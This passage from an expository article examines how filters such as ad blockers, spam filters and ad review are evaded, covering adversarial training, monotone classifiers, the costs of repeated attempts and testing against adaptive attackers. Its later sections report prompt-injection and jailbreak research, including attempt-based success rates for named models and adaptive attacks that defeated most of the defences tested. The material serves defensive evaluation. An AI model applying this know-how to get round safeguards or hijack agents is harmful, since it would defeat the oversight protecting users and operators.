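Tramèr and colleagues replied that visual ad blocking is "a perfect example where this threat model is entirely appropriate". The blocker's opponents have its whole classifier. An ad network has to get a particular ad through, so it can't keep trying new ads until one passes, and readers shouldn't notice anything odd about the ad. In *Adversarial attacks that matter*, a talk about attacks on real systems, Carlini (2021) also credited the ad-blocking research with addressing a realistic threat.

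The reply is right about ad networks that handle other companies' finished ads. An advertiser has more freedom, because it can replace the photograph or order ten new versions, and readers have no original to compare them with. That freedom doesn't weaken the attacks, because if invisible changes are enough to fool a blocker, an advertiser who can also make visible ones will find it at least as easy. But a defence that withstands only invisible changes may fail as soon as someone changes the background colour.

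Real attackers may not use such methods. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients or adversarial examples. They also found that most of the phishing pages a commercial detector could not classify confidently looked unlike anything in its training data. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the conclusion for network intrusions, but cites the same researchers rather than new evidence.

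This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a successful gradient attack could look like an ordinary mistake and companies rarely publish their filters' failures. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients. Still, the history of ad blocking supports them. Facebook beat filters by splitting up a word, and spammers by adding innocent text. Attackers may have kept to simple methods because those were enough. If filters began to stop those methods, anyone with a copy of the model could easily turn to gradients.

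### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training, which helped only a little against YOPO, looks for the parameters θ (the numbers that training adjusts) that solve this problem:

minimise over θ: the average of [maximum over δ in S of loss(x + δ, y; θ)]

Here x is a training example, y is its correct label and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. The loss is high when the classifier is confidently wrong. For each example, the program searches for the change δ that raises the loss most, usually by following the gradient. It then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered example, and repeats both steps many times.

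A classifier that adds up weighted features shows what adversarial training achieves. Suppose an ad scores 3 points above the blocking threshold, and the weights on its three features are 4, −2 and 1. If the advertiser can move each feature by up to 0.5, the worst change lowers the score by 0.5 × (4 + 2 + 1), or 3.5, and the ad gets through. Now suppose adversarial training changes the weights to 2, −1 and 1, which leaves the ad 2.5 points above the threshold. The worst change lowers the score by only 2, so the filter still blocks the ad. But the training covered only changes in S, which here means moves of up to 0.5. If the advertiser can move each feature by 1, the score can fall by 4 and the ad gets through again.

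Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated this with a classifier of handwritten digits by Madry and colleagues, the best defence of its kind at the time. It was designed to withstand changes to each pixel of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody had broken it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background, leaving the digits easy to read, and the classifier got every altered image wrong. They also fooled it by drawing a line across the image at a random angle, which took a median of six tries and no knowledge of the model.

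Defining S by the size of pixel changes is part of the problem. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel makes almost no difference to a person but can change many pixel values a lot. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten robust image classifiers using several measures of size and reported failures that a single measure had missed.

Even within the chosen limit, the protection is incomplete. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from a public leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table shows results for the most robust model on three sets of photographs, with 10, 100 and 1,000 categories.

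| Photographs | Limit per pixel | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Best ordinary model, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024, so better ones may exist. But the leaderboard measures accuracy under attack with a standard set of four attacks, and one tailored to a particular model might do more damage. Robust models also tend to use designs that are weaker to begin with. When Bunzel compared models of the same or similar design, the average loss of ordinary accuracy was 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the test.

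Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose the best ordinary ImageNet model gets every attacked image wrong, and all mistakes are equally bad. The robust model then makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 16% of the images are attacked. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison in which the break-even point for another defence was 7.1%.

An attacker can also leave the image alone and hope the classifier gets it wrong anyway. If a robust ad blocker makes more mistakes on unaltered ads, more of them get through, and advertisers can find those by testing.

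### A score that additions cannot lower

Some defences make one kind of change by an attacker useless, instead of training the classifier on examples of it. Lowd and Meek's attack worked because the spam filters added up evidence, so enough innocent words could cancel out the suspicious ones. A monotone classifier prevents this because adding words to a message can never lower its spam score.

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents an Android malware classifier whose score can't be lowered by adding features to an app. It converts each feature, such as a permission the app requests, into an embedding, then keeps only the highest value in each position across all the embeddings. Suppose three features have values of 0.9, 0.2 and −0.1 in one position. Adding five harmless features with values of −0.4 lowers the sum from 1.0 to −1.0, but the maximum remains 0.9.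 In the rest of the classifier, higher values can only raise the malware score.

None of the five families of attack that Herzog and colleagues tested got past their monotone detector. Earlier monotone detectors gained this protection by no longer counting harmless features in an app's favour, which lowered their detection rate by about 13% in one study. Herzog and colleagues report that their version matches the best ordinary detectors on unaltered apps.

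The guarantee covers only additions, which suits malware detection because deleting part of a program may break it. It might also help against the invisible page elements that A4 and YOPO added to get past request classifiers. It wouldn't stop a publisher from renaming elements or a spammer from deleting a suspicious word. It could make honeypots easier to build, because no amount of innocent content can outweigh one item that looks like an ad.

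### Who moves first

Filtering is much easier if attackers commit to a method first. Gilmer and colleagues note that if attackers choose their method without regard to the filter, their inputs follow a fixed pattern that the filter can learn from samples. Usually, though, the filter must be deployed first, and advertisers test their ads against it.

Brückner and Scheffer modelled spam filtering both ways. In their 2009 "prediction game", the filter and the spammer choose at the same time. In the 2011 version, the filter commits to its parameters w and the spammer then replies:

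choose w to minimise the filter's loss on x′(w), where x′(w) is the mail that minimises the spammer's own loss

The spammer's loss includes the cost of changing the messages. This differs from adversarial training, which prepares the classifier for whatever change would hurt it most. A spammer wants sales and won't make a change that costs more than it earns, so the filter doesn't need to sacrifice accuracy to prepare for such a change.

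Brückner and Scheffer proved that, under certain conditions, the game with simultaneous choices has exactly one Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side can do better by changing only its own. The game that Dalvi and colleagues ran cycled instead. The conditions for the proof include smooth costs that rise at a steady or increasing rate as the changes grow, but many real costs don't behave like that. A new domain, for example, costs the same however many messages the spammer sends from it.

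In *Strategic Classification* (2016), Hardt and colleagues studied people who change their own data to get a favourable decision, for instance on a loan. The institution announces its rule, and an applicant with data x changes it to whatever x′ maximises

value of approval (if x′ passes) − cost of changing x to x′

An ad platform wants to judge advertisers by their original data, before they change it to pass. Suppose the platform gives each advertiser a trust score. Honest advertisers start at 6 or more and scammers start below 6. Approval is worth $300 to every advertiser, and raising the score by one point costs $100. If the platform requires a 6, every scammer who starts at 3 or above will pay to pass. If it requires a 9, only advertisers who start at 6 or above can reach it for $300 or less, so the higher threshold separates the two groups perfectly.

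However, an honest business that starts at 6 now has to spend as much as approval is worth to it. The platform also has to know advertisers' costs and how much approval is worth to them. If it is worth $500 to scammers, those who start at 4 or above will pass the higher threshold too.

Hardt and colleagues proved that an efficient method can learn a nearly optimal rule when the cost of a change depends only on the difference between a number computed from the new data and one computed from the old, as in this example. For arbitrary costs, they proved that finding even an approximately optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. Their model also assumes that applicants know the rule and respond to it perfectly. Advertisers with a copy of an ad blocker come close to meeting this assumption, but those facing a platform's secret review do not.

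### Sixty tries at five per cent

Most advertisers can respond more simply, by testing many versions of an ad. If each version has an independent 5% chance of passing the filter, the chance that at least one of sixty passes is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

If a filter catches 95% of the versions an advertiser submits, the advertiser needs 20 versions on average (1/0.05) to get one through. If the filter catches 99%, the average rises to 100. A gain of four percentage points in recall therefore means the advertiser needs five times as many versions for each ad that passes.

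Whether the attempts are worthwhile depends on what they cost. Let p be the chance that a version passes, c the cost of making and submitting it, and A the price of an account, which the platform closes after k rejections. The expected cost of getting one ad through is

c / p + A / (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)

The first part is the cost of the versions, and the second is the cost of the accounts. The table uses p = 5% and c = $0.50.

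| Price of an account | Closed after 1 rejection | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.08 | $11.60 | $10.56 | $10.20 |
| $30 | $610 | $220 | $85 |
| $300 | $6,010 | $2,113 | $758 |

If an ad that passes the filter earns $200 before the platform removes it, an advertiser who pays $30 per account makes a profit when the platform allows ten rejections per account and a loss when it allows three. If accounts cost $0.08, even closing them after a single rejection hardly affects the advertiser's profit.

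These prices are plausible. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reported in December 2025 that the text-message check needed for a fake Meta account cost $0.08 on average worldwide. An account that can run ads may need more than this check, and when the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large provider's service worked only 21% of the time. Trusted accounts are more expensive. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a site that offers agency accounts for Google Ads for £5 to €300, and Horwitz paid $30 or less for access to protected accounts at Meta. Stricter identity checks can help by raising these prices, even if some scammers still get through. The Cambridge researchers found that a text-message check cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers need photo ID, compared with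 $0.26 in the United States.

A limit on tests reduces the chance of success rather than increasing the resources needed. With 20 tests, the advertiser in the example has a 64% chance of finding a version that passes, compared with 23% with five. An ad blocker can't impose such a limit, because advertisers can run a copy of it as often as they like.

Feedback matters as much as the number of tests. An advertiser who never learns which versions passed, and must choose one for an expensive campaign, still has only a 5% chance of choosing one that passes. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) reviewed documented attacks and found that attackers typically began by looking for a source of feedback they could query without limit. In one case, researchers discovered that the email security company Proofpoint put its model's scores in the headers of messages it scanned, which helped them work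 out how to get past the model.

Facebook's spam filter uses layers to deal with repeated attempts, according to Apruzzese and colleagues. The first layers stop attacks that rely on large numbers of attempts, and few messages reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The result comes after a delay and depends on several layers, so a spammer can't easily tell why an attempt failed.

### When attempts are not independent

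The calculation assumes that every ad has the same chance of passing. Suppose instead that the filter blocks every ad for half of an advertiser's products, while each version of an ad for the other half has a 10% chance of passing. The average is still 5%, but after sixty versions of each ad, only about half the products have one that passed. If the sixty versions differ only in ways that the filter ignores, they will all pass or all fail, and the chance that at least one passes stays at 5%.

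Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed a formula for attacks on language models when some targets are harder than others. They assume that the chances of success follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities. After a large number of attempts N,

share of targets with at least one success ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

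C and α depend on how the chance of success varies across targets. A low α means that many targets are nearly impossible, so the success rate rises slowly with further attempts. For example, one distribution with an average chance of 5% per attempt has an α of 0.4 and a C of about 2.2. After 60 attempts on each target, at least one has succeeded against roughly 57% of targets, compared with 95% if all were equally hard. Using 100 attempts per target, the researchers predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points.

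Tests of prompt injection show how much this matters. Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures for two recent models, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives them for an older one. The last column is calculated from the single-attempt rate, as if all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

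| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | Implied success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The simple formula overestimated the attackers' success rate every time, and by more as the number of attempts grew. But the single-attempt rate of 4.7% would still have been far too low an estimate of the 63% they eventually reached.

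Dependence can also help the advertiser. An advertiser who learns from each rejection can make the next version more likely to pass, as the rewriting program in *EvoHarmBench* did. A successful disguise may also be reusable. If it costs $610 to find and works on 1,000 ads, it costs 61 cents per ad. Tramèr and colleagues' transparent pattern and the spammers' lists of good words were valuable because they could be reused. Even if a filter can't prevent the first success, retraining it before the advertiser has reused the disguise many times can make the disguise less profitable.

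### Testing a defence against someone who knows it

Researchers have often overestimated their defences by testing them only against attacks designed for something else. Gilmer and colleagues report that by 2018, three papers by Carlini, Wagner and Athalye had shown that 18 defences in total were less robust than their makers had reported. Gilmer and colleagues also describe a warning sign of a weak test, which they call hardness inversion, where the defence seems to do better against an attacker with more freedom. This happened in the evaluation of AdVersa.

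The same mistake recurred with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 defences against prompt injection and users seeking forbidden answers. Most of the defences' makers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after testing with a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose attack program given little computing time. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences that had let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks let through over 95% of the adapted ones. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 people, who beat the defences in every scenario they tried.

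*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) reports a similar outcome from another competition, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once. A single failure per model means little across that many attempts, so the success rates are more informative.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power. That is the right test for an ad blocker, which anyone can copy and study for as long as they like, but it is less informative about a platform's ad review, where every failed attempt may lose the attacker an account. Apruzzese and colleagues found that of 88 papers on attacks and defences in machine learning, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted the attackers' working time. They also looked at a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector. The winners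 needed only 320 queries but were the last to submit. The third-placed team used 608 queries but submitted first, so a criminal in a hurry might prefer its approach.

In a good test of an ad filter, people who understand the filter could redesign ads freely, and the testers would report how many ads passed after one, ten and a hundred attempts and how much those attempts cost. The testers would also count the harmless items the filter blocked and repeat the attack after retraining it.

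The testers should also check whether the ads that pass still work on people. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, showed 126 people a set of web pages, including real phishing pages that a commercial detector had missed. Some of these fooled almost everyone, but others were so badly made that most people recognised them. A filter's makers could reasonably work on catching the convincing ads first.
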